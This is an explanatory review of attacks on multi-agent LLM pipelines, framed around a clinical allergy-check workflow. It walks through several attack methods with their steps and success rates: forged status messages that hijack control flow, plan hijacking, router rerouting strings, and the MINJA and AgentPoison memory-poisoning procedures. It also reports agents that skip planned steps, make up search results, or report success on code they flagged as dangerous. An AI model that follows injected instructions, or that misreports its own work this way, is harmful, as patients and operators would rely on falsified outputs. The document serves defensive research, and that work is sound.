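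The evidence is also more likely to reveal theft than sabotage. Much of it comes from decoys, which no patients or clinicians use, so someone who wanted to influence a prescription would gain nothing by attacking one. Sysdig recommends detection rules that flag suspicious commands, reads of password files and connections to unfamiliar servers. An intruder who logged in with a stolen key and edited one step of a hospital's flow might not trigger any of these rules. The absence of such cases is therefore good evidence about what mass attackers do with Langflow, but weak evidence about what a targeted attacker or a dishonest employee would do.

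## What happens when tasks are added, skipped or sent to the wrong place?

None of the known intruders rewrote a workflow to change its answers, so most of the evidence on the effects of doing so comes from experiments. Researchers build a pipeline of several agents, plant text where one of them will read it, and record what the others do. Few of these pipelines are clinical, but the experiments test task injection and task mismanagement, the same manipulations that could alter the plan in the clinician's case.

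### Changing the clinician's plan

According to Nagaraja and Bahsi, an attacker can inject a task to request sensitive data, alter the constraints on the model's output or force a call to an unsafe tool. Task mismanagement affects steps already in the plan. If the orchestrator postpones a step indefinitely, it has in effect skipped it.

| Change | In the clinician's plan | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
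| Step added | A new task sends the patient's record to an outside address | The answer is correct, but the record leaks |
| Step skipped | The allergy lookup never runs | The model recommends amoxicillin, and the final rule passes it |
| Order changed | The output check runs after the display | The clinician reads a wrong draft before the rule rejects it |
| Task misrouted | The allergy question goes to the knowledge base instead of the patient's record | The context describes penicillin allergy in general and omits this patient's |

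Such changes don't require a sophisticated attack. In their goal-driven assessment, Nagaraja and Bahsi give the example of a developer who edits the orchestrator's configuration so that it skips "allergy screening" before treatment.

Tasks can also be added, skipped or misdirected by accident. TRAIL, a benchmark of recorded agent runs with errors labelled by people, has a category for failures to coordinate subtasks and monitor progress. *EDGE* (2026), a paper on tracing several errors in the same run, lists what to extract from the log in such a case, including the intended plan, any prerequisite that the agent skipped and the agent or tool that should have received the next task. A log can therefore show that a step is missing without showing whether anyone removed it deliberately.

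### Why a written plan does not bind the agents

When developers write the eight steps as program code, skipping one requires a bug or a change to the code, such as the replacement workflows that Langflow accepted from strangers. In many agent systems, however, a model writes the plan in English, and the plan becomes part of the context for later calls. The instruction "Fetch the allergies" makes the next model likely to request them, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If a later passage includes a claim that a pharmacist has already checked the allergies, the model may follow that claim instead of the plan.

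*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) writes π = ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩ for the steps that the planner declares and π̂ for the steps that the agents carry out. The plan is binding only if π̂ = π and a mechanism rejects any other run. Current frameworks have no such mechanism, and the orchestrator accepts the planner's report that the work is complete. An attacker who can forge that report can end the run early, after step j < k, so that π̂ = ⟨s₁, …, sⱼ⟩.

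Agents cut their plans short even when nobody attacks them. In one of the TRAIL runs that Bappy and colleagues examined, an agent planned six steps to identify a chemical compound. The first search failed, and the agent concluded that the compound was "diamond" without retrieving anything. The log contains no record of steps 2 to 6. In another run, the agent planned four retrieval steps, carried out none of them and gave its final answer at step 2, claiming to know it from the literature.

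Requiring π̂ = π would also rule out useful behaviour. The planner in openCHA revises its plan when a result raises a further question, and a strict check would reject the revised run. The clinician only needs a few steps to always happen, in the right order.

Text stored in an agent's memory can also change which tool it chooses. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) reports tests of agents built with LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common frameworks, in which the default configuration favoured a safe tool over a risky one. After the researchers planted malicious text in the agents' memory, the agents chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials. They never did so with harmless memory or with no planted memory, so the content of the text caused the change. Malicious memory also frequently led agents to reorder their steps in ways that broke a sequence that safety depended on.

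### False reports that redirect the orchestrator

An orchestrator that runs on a language model decides what to do next partly from reports on what has just happened. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish data, the content an agent produces, from metadata, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. In the clinician's case, "penicillin, facial swelling, 2019" is data and "allergy lookup complete" is metadata. An attacker who forges the metadata can prevent the lookup without altering the patient's record.

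Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking. The simplest version of their attack works as follows.

1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file, which an attacker wrote.
2. The orchestrator gives the task to an agent that reads files.
3. The file's text imitates an error message. It claims that nobody can view the file without first running it as a program.
4. The file-reading agent passes this text back, and the orchestrator treats it as a report from its own agent about a failed task.
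5. The orchestrator asks another agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate permissions uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The attacker cannot give the orchestrator orders, but the file-reading agent can send it a report that contains the attacker's words.

The researchers tested the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with models from OpenAI and Google. AutoGen can coordinate agents in several ways. Magentic-One uses a central orchestrator that keeps a written ledger of tasks, Selector uses one without a ledger, and Round Robin consults the agents in a fixed order. In the main test, a web page led the system to download and open a malicious file. The table shows how often each combination ran the attacker's code, with 60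 trials planned for each (two wordings of the user's request, three styles of false error and ten repetitions). The last column covers three older templates for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read.

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injection templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
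| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | No result |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | No result | No result | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

Triedman and colleagues summarise these results as averages of 45% to 64%, which is too low for AutoGen. Their individual results for the web attack average 67%, 70% and 77% for AutoGen's three orchestrators. The averages they report match their individual results for another attack, which used a file already on the user's computer, so the paper appears to have swapped the two sets of averages.

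The models' tendency to refuse harmful requests gave them little protection. When the researchers asked directly for the malicious action, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. But in one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and noted it in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run.

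The false error message used in control-flow hijacking is a prompt injection in the form of a status report, although the researchers present the attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents instead of a single agent's reasoning. The message contains instructions, and the orchestration error results when a model follows them. The low figures in the last column show that three older templates failed, but a better-designed injection might have done well without imitating an error.

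The Round Robin results also complicate the idea of hijacking. The attack succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, even though the order of agents is fixed and a false report cannot change whose turn comes next. The agent that runs code always gets a turn, so the attack only has to change what that agent does.

Similar attacks still work on much newer models. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks that use several skills, which are packages of instructions an agent loads for particular jobs. Chains of malicious skills caused unwanted actions in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%) across six models, and in 84.3% of attempts on GPT-5.4. The user's own task often suffered very little, so a user who judged the system by its results would have had little reason to suspect an attack. In one set of runs, 86.7% of attempts to send data to an outside party succeeded, while the score for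 the legitimate task fell from 77.7% to 76.5%.

One of these attacks is almost purely task injection, sending the agent back to do another unit of work instead of finishing. Depending on the model, agents used 2.2 to 36.4 times as many tokens per task as without the attack. GPT-5.4 used 15 times as many, and its work passed 80.5% of the tests, compared with 88.5% normally. In a clinic, this would mostly mean higher bills and slower answers.

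Other recent tests found lower rates. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports attacks on a six-agent system in which the attacker controlled some of the content but none of the agents. Inputs that tried to redefine the task partway through succeeded 16% of the time, and injections through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that reached the orchestrator through another agent's output succeeded 28% of the time, but they did the most damage when they worked, because one compromised agent then affected the whole system. The systems, goals and definitions of success differ from those in the skills study, so the gap between 16% and 74% doesn't show that either system is safer.

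### Boundaries between agents

Bappy and colleagues' general explanation for such results is that false content spreads because pipelines do not verify messages between agents, so whatever one agent accepts reaches the others as trusted input. They identify three boundaries that lack a check.

- The content boundary separates outside data from instructions. If C_data is the set of tokens from outside sources and C_instr the set of tokens in the operator's instructions, the rule is C_data ∩ C_instr = ∅, meaning that no token belongs to both. In practice, the agent reads the two together and may follow either.
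- The delegation boundary separates the declared plan from the steps that agents carry out. Its rule is π̂ = π.
- The identity boundary separates an agent from any other process that answers in its place. A process p should count as agent aᵢ if and only if verify(p, aᵢ) = 1, where verify is a cryptographic check of the process's credentials. Current frameworks accept whatever responds at the agent's position, including when they repeat a call that failed.

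To find attacks that exploit these boundaries, the researchers went through 147 TRAIL runs containing 836 labelled errors. They kept the types of error that an attacker could trigger, that recurred at the same point in several runs and that affected later steps. They sorted the remaining 452 errors, from 108 runs, into four classes and designed an attack to match each one.

Bappy and colleagues describe the runs as production traces, but the runs come from two public benchmarks, GAIA (questions for general assistants) and SWE-Bench Lite (software repairs). The SWE-Bench runs used a single agent, so they cannot show one agent taking another's place. In most of the SWE-Bench runs that they count under identity, the agent repeated a tool call after an error without checking that the same tool had answered. By the paper's percentages, SWE-Bench runs make up about a third of the 77 runs in that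 class.

The link between ordinary errors and attacks is also weak. The example for prompt injection is an agent that claimed its search agent had found something, though it had run no search. The agent made up the result without any planted text. TRAIL gave all 147 runs a perfect security score, which the researchers take as proof that existing evaluation tools miss these weaknesses. But nobody attacked the runs, so the scores may be correct. The traces show that agents skip steps and accept unsupported results, which an attacker might exploit, but they don't show that an attack would work.

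The experiment tested these attacks on one pipeline of ten agents: an orchestrator, a planner, two researchers, an analyst, a coder, a reviewer, a critic, a summariser and a validator. The pipeline was run with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, using three increasingly strong versions of each attack.

| Attack | Boundary | What the attacker does | What counts as success | Runs with a related fault | Success rate |
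|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Content | Plants instructions in a page that an agent retrieves | The text passes through at least two further steps without a warning | 102 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Consensus poisoning | Delegation | Supplies a false plan or a false verdict from a reviewer | The orchestrator accepts it without verification | 78 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Plan hijacking | Delegation | Signals that the task is already complete | Agents comply with less than half of the plan | 56 | 0.81–0.86 |
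| Agent substitution | Identity | Replaces one or more agents | Later agents accept the false output and pass it on | 77 | 0.76–0.78 |

The pipeline answered 80% of the tasks correctly when nobody attacked it. Accuracy fell under all four attacks. It fell most under prompt injection and least under agent substitution, where the review agents filtered out some of the false output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust to the attacks and GPT-5-mini the least, although GPT-5-mini was the more accurate of the two without an attack.

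The pipeline rarely recovered once an attack had succeeded. The highest recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under agent substitution, and no model reached 10% under prompt injection or plan hijacking. Injected text usually travelled through four to six steps. Plan hijacking affected fewer than two, because it prevented the later agents from running, including any reviewer that could have caught the error.

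The paper contradicts itself about which attack works best. Its text ranks prompt injection as the most effective and plan hijacking second, but the ranges it reports put plan hijacking first and prompt injection last. Swapping the two ranges would not fix this, because plan hijacking would then be last instead of second. The ranges suggest that plan hijacking succeeded most often, but the ranking remains unresolved.

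The number of runs is also uncertain. Bappy and colleagues report 1,080 attack runs on 20 tasks, but 20 tasks, three versions, four attacks and three models multiply to only 720. With 30 tasks, the total would be 1,080, and one clean run per task and model would give the 90 clean runs they report. Most likely, they used 30 tasks and the 20 is a mistake.

### Does the pipeline matter more than the model?

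The study's main conclusion is that vulnerability comes from the pipeline's structure and that changing the model makes only a marginal difference. Bappy and colleagues report that success rates varied by up to 0.07 between models but by 0.25 between attacks, and they attribute the larger variation to the pipeline. However, their own success rates for prompt injection range from 0.61 to 0.72 between models, a difference of 0.11 rather than 0.07.

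A more serious problem is that the researchers never changed the pipeline. All four attacks ran against the same ten agents in the same arrangement, so the results varied because of the attacks themselves and the different definitions of success. Getting text past two steps, for example, is a different test from making agents abandon half a plan. To measure the effect of structure, the researchers would have had to run the same attack with the same model on several pipelines.

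They also give a formal argument. Let S be the probability that attack k succeeds against pipeline G running on model M. For each message m that crosses a link e between agents, let Bₖ(m, e) equal 1 if the message respects the boundary that the attack targets, and 0 if it violates it. Then

S(G, M, k) = Pr[Bₖ(m, e) = 0].

Because M does not appear on the right-hand side, Bappy and colleagues conclude that changing the model leaves S unchanged. But the probability does depend on M, because the models write the messages, and a model that ignores a planted instruction writes different messages from one that obeys it. Leaving M out of the equation assumes the conclusion, and the measured differences between models contradict the equation if we take it literally.

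The sample is too small to show how much the three models differ. Each combination of attack and model had 60 runs with 20 tasks, or 90 with 30 tasks. A measured success rate of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 percentage points either way, and probably more, because the three versions of an attack share the same tasks. The models may be nearly equal or differ by considerably more than the results suggest.

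Studies that varied both the model and the pipeline found that both affected the results. In Triedman and colleagues' web attack, Gemini 1.5 Pro ran the attacker's code in 88% of trials under Magentic-One but only 14% under MetaGPT. Under MetaGPT, the rate ranged from 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 90% with GPT-4o. MetaGPT would have ranked as the most dangerous framework in a test of GPT-4o alone, but as the safest in a test of only the Gemini models.

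Newer models can also make an attack more expensive to develop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of malicious text that spreads from agent to agent, reports that it took 4,002 development jobs to find a version that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. They do not consider Grok 4.6 immune, since a larger budget might have succeeded, but the cost still matters when attackers have limited resources.

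Changing the pipeline can remove a route of attack altogether, which a better model cannot do. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes the redesign of a medical application that helps identify Covid-19. In the original version, a logged-in user could intercept their own request and change fields that the server then copied into the model's prompt. The redesigned server no longer uses those fields to build the prompt, so this attack fails with any model. The researchers still had to test two other routes, through free-text fields in the patient's notes and through poisoned X-ray records, because the model still read both.

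Bappy and colleagues are therefore right that some checks belong outside the model, but their experiment does not show that the choice of model matters little. A pipeline's structure determines which routes an attacker can use, and the model affects how often attacks on those routes succeed.

### The orchestrator as a single point of failure

If every task passes through one orchestrator, an attacker who controls it controls the whole run. For this reason, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) warn in *TAMAS* that central orchestrators create a single point of failure. Their benchmark has 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They tested ten models, the newest from 2025, in four-agent systems built with AutoGen and CrewAI.

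Their warning is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it directly, because none of its six types of attack takes over the orchestrator itself. The attacks work through the user's prompt, tool results or compromised agents under the orchestrator. The results even suggest that a central orchestrator can help. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in an average of 27.4% of trials under Magentic-One, compared with 56.4% when the same agents took turns in a fixed order. This may be because a central orchestrator compares each result with the original task before it assigns the next step, whereas agents in a fixed sequence act on whatever they receive.

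This advantage held only under certain conditions. When the attacker added the malicious instruction to the user's own request, the attack succeeded in about 80% of trials under both arrangements, presumably because the orchestrator had no uncorrupted version of the task. In CrewAI, the average safety score was nearly the same with a central orchestrator (37.09%) as without one (35.98%). The results also depended on the model. Under Magentic-One, indirect injection succeeded in 15.6% of trials with closed models and 39.2% with open ones.

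These findings are compatible with the warning, because a central orchestrator may be harder to mislead through a single tool result but cause more harm once an attacker misleads it, as *Beyond Single-Model Injection* found.

### Tricking a model router

Some pipelines use a router that estimates how difficult each question is, then sends hard questions to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheaper model. An attacker who can influence this choice can misroute a question without access to the orchestrator's code.

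Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) introduced the term control plane integrity in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. The control plane is the software that coordinates one or more models, and it has integrity if hostile inputs cannot subvert its decisions about which model to call and with what text. The routers they studied give each question x a score r(x) and send it to the stronger model if the score reaches a threshold τ, or to the weaker one otherwise.

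Asking the router to treat a question as complex did not work well, because these routers are trained to score text and they score an instruction like any other text. The researchers instead searched for a short string of tokens that raised the score when placed in front of a question. Their program changed one token at a time and kept whichever version scored highest. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish, but it works for many different questions, so the attacker has to find it only once.

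An attacker can make a router send a question to a stronger model instead of a weaker one by adding a string to the question. This was tested on four open-source routers with general conversation, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and the attacker had full knowledge of each router. Between 73% and 100% of the questions that had gone to the weaker model now went to the stronger one, and no question moved in the opposite direction. The added string rarely spoiled the answers, and mathematics scores rose by 13 to 20 percentage points because the stronger model was much better at the subject. The attack also worked on routers whose details the attacker did not know, including commercial ones.

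These attacks raise the operator's costs, but a patient would benefit from the better model. The danger to patients comes from attacks that send their questions to the weaker model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four routers against attacks meant to raise costs, lower the quality of answers or get around safety measures. The weaker model solved 14 of 100 mathematics problems and the stronger one solved 58, so a single wrong choice by the router could greatly reduce a user's chance of a correct answer. The routers were most vulnerable to attacks that raise costs, and one router failed every time on nearly all benchmarks. Forcing a router to choose the weaker model therefore appears to be harder, at least with existing attacks.

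To lower the quality of someone else's answer, the attacker also has to add the string to that person's question, for example by intercepting it on the way to the router. An attacker can get around safety measures more easily because they ask the question themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that users got harmful answers from GPT-5, which has a built-in router, by adding "Respond quickly" so that the request went to a faster model with weaker safeguards. Plain instructions may work on some commercial routers, although they failed on the ones Shafran and colleagues tested.

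Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector that compares each incoming question with ordinary ones and blocks it if it looks manipulated. The detector caught more than 99% of existing attacks and wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of normal questions on average. Shafran and colleagues tested a simpler filter that looked for unnatural text. It was less effective because they could generate strings that read more naturally and still changed the router's choice.

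## How does poisoned memory steer later answers?

An altered plan usually affects a single run, but text that a pipeline saves and reads back can affect answers to other people's questions weeks later, after the attacker has disconnected. Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious content in this saved text. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) divides the attack into a planting stage and a trigger stage, in which a later, often harmless request brings the content back into use.

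### Where a false entry can sit

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, which holds its reasoning and actions while it works on one question, from its long-term memory, which keeps records of past questions and answers. Most pipelines also keep a conversation history, and many store a plan.

| Store | Who can write to it | Who reads it | How long a false entry lasts |
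|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary buffer, such as openCHA's Data Pipe | The task executor, and any tool whose results it saves | Later steps of the same request | Until the request ends, if the orchestrator then clears the buffer |
| Conversation history | The user, the model, and the software that stores or resends the turns | The model, at every later turn | Until the conversation ends or someone deletes it |
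| Long-term memory | The orchestrator, which may save text from any user, document or tool | Later sessions, including other users' sessions if they share the memory | Until someone deletes it or better matches displace it |
| Stored plan | The planner, and anyone who can edit the file or database that holds it | The planner and the executor, after each step | Until the task ends, or indefinitely in a saved workflow |

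False entries can also move from one store to another. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory laundering", in which a summary rewords earlier content and later calls reuse the summary. If the orchestrator then deletes the conversation but keeps the summary, later calls still receive the false claim.

Nagaraja and Bahsi count unvalidated shared memory as a compromise of the workflow in itself. A pipeline that saves whatever its users type may therefore meet their precondition for memory poisoning before anyone attacks it.

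### From a planted record to a wrong answer

Suppose the clinician's assistant keeps a record of every question it has answered and uses similar records as examples for new ones. EHRAgent, a research agent that answers questions about patients by writing code to search hospital databases, works in this way. Each record pairs an earlier question qᵢ with the reasoning Rᵢ that followed it. When a new question q arrives, an encoder E turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The orchestrator then ranks the records by cosine similarity:

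sim(q, qᵢ) = E(q)·E(qᵢ) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(qᵢ)‖).

The pipeline puts the k best matches in the context before the new question, so the model receives (q₁, R₁), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q.

Dong and colleagues designed an attack on such memories called MINJA (Memory INJection Attack). The attacker needs only an ordinary account on an assistant whose users share one memory. Patient A is the one with the penicillin allergy, and patient B has no allergies.

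1. The attacker asks a routine question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now filed under B's number.
2. The agent accepts the note. Its reasoning begins with the statement that A's data is under B, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, and it then looks up B. The orchestrator saves the question and the reasoning as a completed task.
3. The attacker asks again several times and shortens the note each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier records and imitates them, so it keeps producing the bridging step with less and less prompting. In the end, the memory holds a normal question about A paired with reasoning that uses B's record.
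4. Later, the clinician asks whether A can have amoxicillin. The orchestrator searches for similar questions and finds the attacker's, which concern the same patient and contain nothing unusual.
5. The records enter the context as examples of how the agent handled such questions before. The model repeats the pattern, reads B's empty allergy list and recommends amoxicillin.

Developers supply past records so that the model will imitate them, and a model that follows a false record is using its memory as they intended. The false record also resembles the agent's own work because the agent wrote it. The final rule that compares drugs with allergies doesn't help if it uses the same redirected patient number.

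### Tests on health-record agents

The first well-known attack of this kind assumed a more powerful attacker. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, let the attacker write a few records directly into the memory, and the attack worked only when the victim's question contained a trigger phrase. To choose the trigger x, the attacker minimises

L_uni(x) + λ·L_cpt(x).

The first term falls as questions containing the trigger move away from ordinary questions in the encoder's vector space. The second falls as the questions with the trigger move closer together, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The poisoned records contain the same trigger, so they occupy an otherwise empty region of the space, along with these questions. A question with the trigger therefore retrieves the poisoned records, while other questions retrieve normal ones. Two further conditions keep the trigger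 readable and make the model likely to carry out the attacker's action.

EHRAgent's memory starts with four records. Almost every attack Chen and colleagues tried succeeded against a memory that small, so they expanded it to about 700 records and then added two poisoned ones. With GPT-3.5 and a two-token trigger, the agent retrieved poisoned records in 98.9% of tests, and the attack achieved its final effect in 58.3%. Accuracy on questions without the trigger was 72.9%, compared with 73.0% before the attack.

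The results for Llama 3 are harder to interpret. One version of the agent produced the malicious action in 21.5% of tests, but the action's effect occurred in 65.6%, although the effect is supposed to depend on the action. The paper's abstract also gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%. That is true of the study's two larger memories, but in this one, two records in 700 were poisoned, or about 0.3%.

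Unlike AgentPoison, MINJA requires neither direct access to the memory nor a trigger in the victim's question. Dong and colleagues tested it on EHRAgent with GPT-4 and two databases of real patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. In MIMIC-III, the attacker tried to redirect questions about one patient to another. For each of nine pairs of patients, the researchers mixed 15 attack questions with 50 legitimate ones that did not mention the first patient, then asked 30 test questions about that patient. In eICU, the attacker tried to replace one medication with another.

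| | MIMIC-III, patients swapped | eICU, medications swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Attack questions that planted a false record | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| Test questions that produced the false reasoning | 57.0% | 90.0% |
| Range across the nine pairs | 43.3–76.7% | 86.7–96.7% |
| Average change in performance on other questions | Under 1 percentage point | None |

A hospital that monitored only the assistant's overall accuracy would probably have missed either attack.

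These rates measure false reasoning, which is slightly different from false answers. Dong and colleagues counted a test as successful if the response contained the attacker's reasoning steps, whether or not the agent completed the task. They also assumed that all users share one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

EHRAgent saved every run. In another experiment, a shopping agent saved only the runs that its user found satisfactory, yet MINJA succeeded 77.4% of the time with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o. User approval is presumably a weak filter when attackers can approve their own runs.

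### When the memory already holds legitimate records

A hospital assistant that had been running for months would have more records in memory than Dong and colleagues' agent did. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, therefore repeated MINJA with six legitimate records already stored. Four were general health questions. The other two were about the victim but didn't ask for the same information as the test question, which was how long the patient's last stay in intensive care had lasted. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the attacker's note on one pair of patients.

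Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of legitimate questions, using three pairs for each database. The table shows both sets of results.

| Test | Fewest legitimate entries | Attack success | Most legitimate entries | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | None | 62% | 6 records | 6.67% |
| Sunil and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52.94% | 6 records | 0% |
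| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4, MIMIC-III | 25 questions | 68.9% | 100 questions | 31.1% |
| Dong and colleagues, GPT-4, eICU | 25 questions | 95.6% | 100 questions | 88.9% |

Legitimate records take up some of the few places in the context that false ones could fill. With GPT-4o-mini, they often kept the attacker's records out. The Llama agent still stored nearly all of the attacker's records, but it followed the correct examples. Doubling the attack questions from two to four made no significant difference. The attack's success rate did rise significantly when the orchestrator supplied ten records instead of three, from 6% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% for Llama. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reaches the same conclusion more generally, that saving and retrieving a lot of text helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

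The size of a real hospital's record system probably protects against the attack less than Sunil and colleagues suggest. They infer that the attack would be very difficult there because such systems can easily hold millions of records. But the attacker's records compete only with those that resemble the clinician's question. These are mostly records about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient has none. In Dong and colleagues' eICU test, 100 legitimate questions that did not mention the victim's medication barely reduced the attack's success.

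The retest also differed from the original in ways that may have weakened the attack. It used smaller models and two to four attack questions instead of 15. It retrieved records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, so any record that mentioned a second patient's number scored as less similar. Dong and colleagues retrieved records by meaning instead, and MINJA's success was stable across six encoders.

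AgentPoison succeeded against a memory holding 700 legitimate records because its trigger moves the question to a part of the vector space away from those records. This suggests that a full memory protects better against an attacker who imitates ordinary questions than against one who can write to the memory and get a trigger into the victim's question.

Research on memory poisoning often assumes unrealistic conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for needing the agent to store the same malicious text hundreds of times, which any memory that removes duplicates would prevent.

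The health-record tests used models from 2024 or earlier. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with five memory systems. Their tasks covered office work, travel, banking and messaging, not medicine. They added malicious text to a tool result once, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. The ranges below cover the five memory systems.

| Memory at the start | Malicious text | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
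|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Basic | 7.8–21.0% | 14.5–45.7% |
| Empty | Tuned to the memory system | 9.3–46.3% | 30.1–71.0% |
| About 50 earlier conversations | One text per run | 0–5.3% | 0–45.2% |

The runs in the last row also mixed all four kinds of work, which lowers the rates somewhat. But every system was less affected than in similar mixed runs without the earlier conversations, so legitimate memory again weakened the attack. The remaining effect looks much smaller when measured per task than per run. With a system called Memora, the planted text affected 5.3% of later tasks but 45.2% of runs. For a hospital assistant that answers thousands of questions, a low rate per question could still mean many wrong answers.

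The results depended heavily on the memory system. Four of the five systems stored the malicious text almost every time. The fifth, Mem0, uses a language model to extract facts from each session and stored the text in only about half to three-quarters of runs. Graphiti kept the text, but it retrieves short statements about how things are related, and these often left the text out. Letta lost the text when its memory already held other conversations, but when its memory started empty, the text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

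Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that obeys it saves the result as another completed task. Later sessions may then retrieve the original, the copy or both. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, and suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like established practice. With the tuned text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal more often in later tasks than in the task where it first read the text. Similarly, *Plant, Persist, Trigger* reports that agents that usually resist an attack within a single request may still follow one spread over several. Testing an assistant one request at a time can therefore underestimate the risk.

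### False steps in a stored plan

A stored plan is a more direct target, because the agent consults it to decide what to do next. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested an attack on the stored plan of Agent-E, which operates a web browser for its user. Agent-E's planner writes a list of steps, a second agent carries them out, and the planner checks progress against the list after each step. The attacker adds to the stored list, so the planner receives the altered version instead of the original. The attacker could not change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code.

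The researchers edited the plan themselves, so their results show what happens after an attacker gains write access. They argue that such access is realistic because many agents store their state on the user's device or with an outside service, and they cite a DeepSeek database that exposed chat histories to the public internet.

An added step worked best when it seemed to follow from the user's task. The planner rejected every instruction to send private data to an outside site when the instruction was unrelated to the request. It accepted 35.6% of instructions that matched the request's topic, and 53.3% when intermediate steps connected the request to the instruction. For a recipe search, those steps might be to find restaurants that serve the dish and look up the user's address to choose the nearest.

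Patlan and colleagues then added two defenses against prompt injection, marking all web content as data and telling the model not to misuse its tools. These greatly reduced attacks through web pages, but plan injection still succeeded in 46% of tests. Browser-use, an agent with no separate planner, followed false entries in its stored history in 63% of tests. The markers probably made little difference because they surround content from outside, while the agent treats the plan and the history as its own work. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

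The type of question mattered even more. False steps that matched the topic changed 94.7% of answers to opinion questions but only 18.7% of answers to factual questions. The lower rate may not hold for factual questions about a particular patient. The factual tests used general knowledge, such as which country has the largest population, so GPT-4o could compare the false step with what it had learned in training. No model learns a particular patient's allergies that way. If a stored plan falsely marks the allergy check as complete, the model has nothing to compare it with unless the pipeline fetches the record again.

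### One patient's data in another patient's answer

The same stores can mix up patients' data without an attacker. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest two causes for cross-patient contamination, a misdirected memory pointer and state that an agent fails to clear, and both are ordinary software bugs.

A pointer tells the software where to find a piece of data. Suppose the orchestrator uses the current patient's number as a pointer and keeps it in one place for all users. One clinician's request stores patient A's number, and a moment later another clinician's request overwrites it with patient B's. When the first request reaches its allergy lookup, it fetches patient B's record. Testers who send one request at a time would never see this error.

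Uncleared state works differently, by carrying a value from one task into the next. Suppose an agent finishes with patient B and keeps B's allergy result in its buffer. When it starts on patient A, the lookup times out and nothing replaces the old value. Because the buffer still holds an allergy result, the orchestrator copies it into the context for A.

Similarity search can also return the wrong patient's records if it searches all patients' records together without filtering by patient, because clinical questions about different patients often have almost the same wording. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study called MemLeak that traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled search.

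An agent can retrieve contaminated context and still give an uncontaminated answer. In one example from *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an agent retrieved another patient's lab results but wrote only about the right patient's symptoms and care. An automated judge still marked the response as a leak for referring to the other patient, whom it never mentioned, so counts of contamination that rely on such judges may be too high.

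Keeping each user's memory separate would not prevent every mix-up, because one user may ask about several people. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of 18 models with stored memories about their users, reports a 45.1% failure rate for applying the user's own attributes to someone else. For example, a parent with a penicillin allergy who asks about a child's medicine could receive an answer based on the parent's allergy. Information can also carry over from one of a user's tasks to another. In a constructed scenario from *Are You Sure?* (2026), an assistant booked a medical appointment and then a flight, and included the user's recent heart surgery in the flight's special requirements.

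Nagaraja and Bahsi rate cross-patient contamination 3 out of 5 for both likelihood ("possible") and impact ("moderate"). They judge that it usually affects individual interactions and that staff can often reverse it after an audit or by intervening. Reversing it depends on someone noticing the contamination, which is difficult when the answer agrees with the record the assistant consulted.

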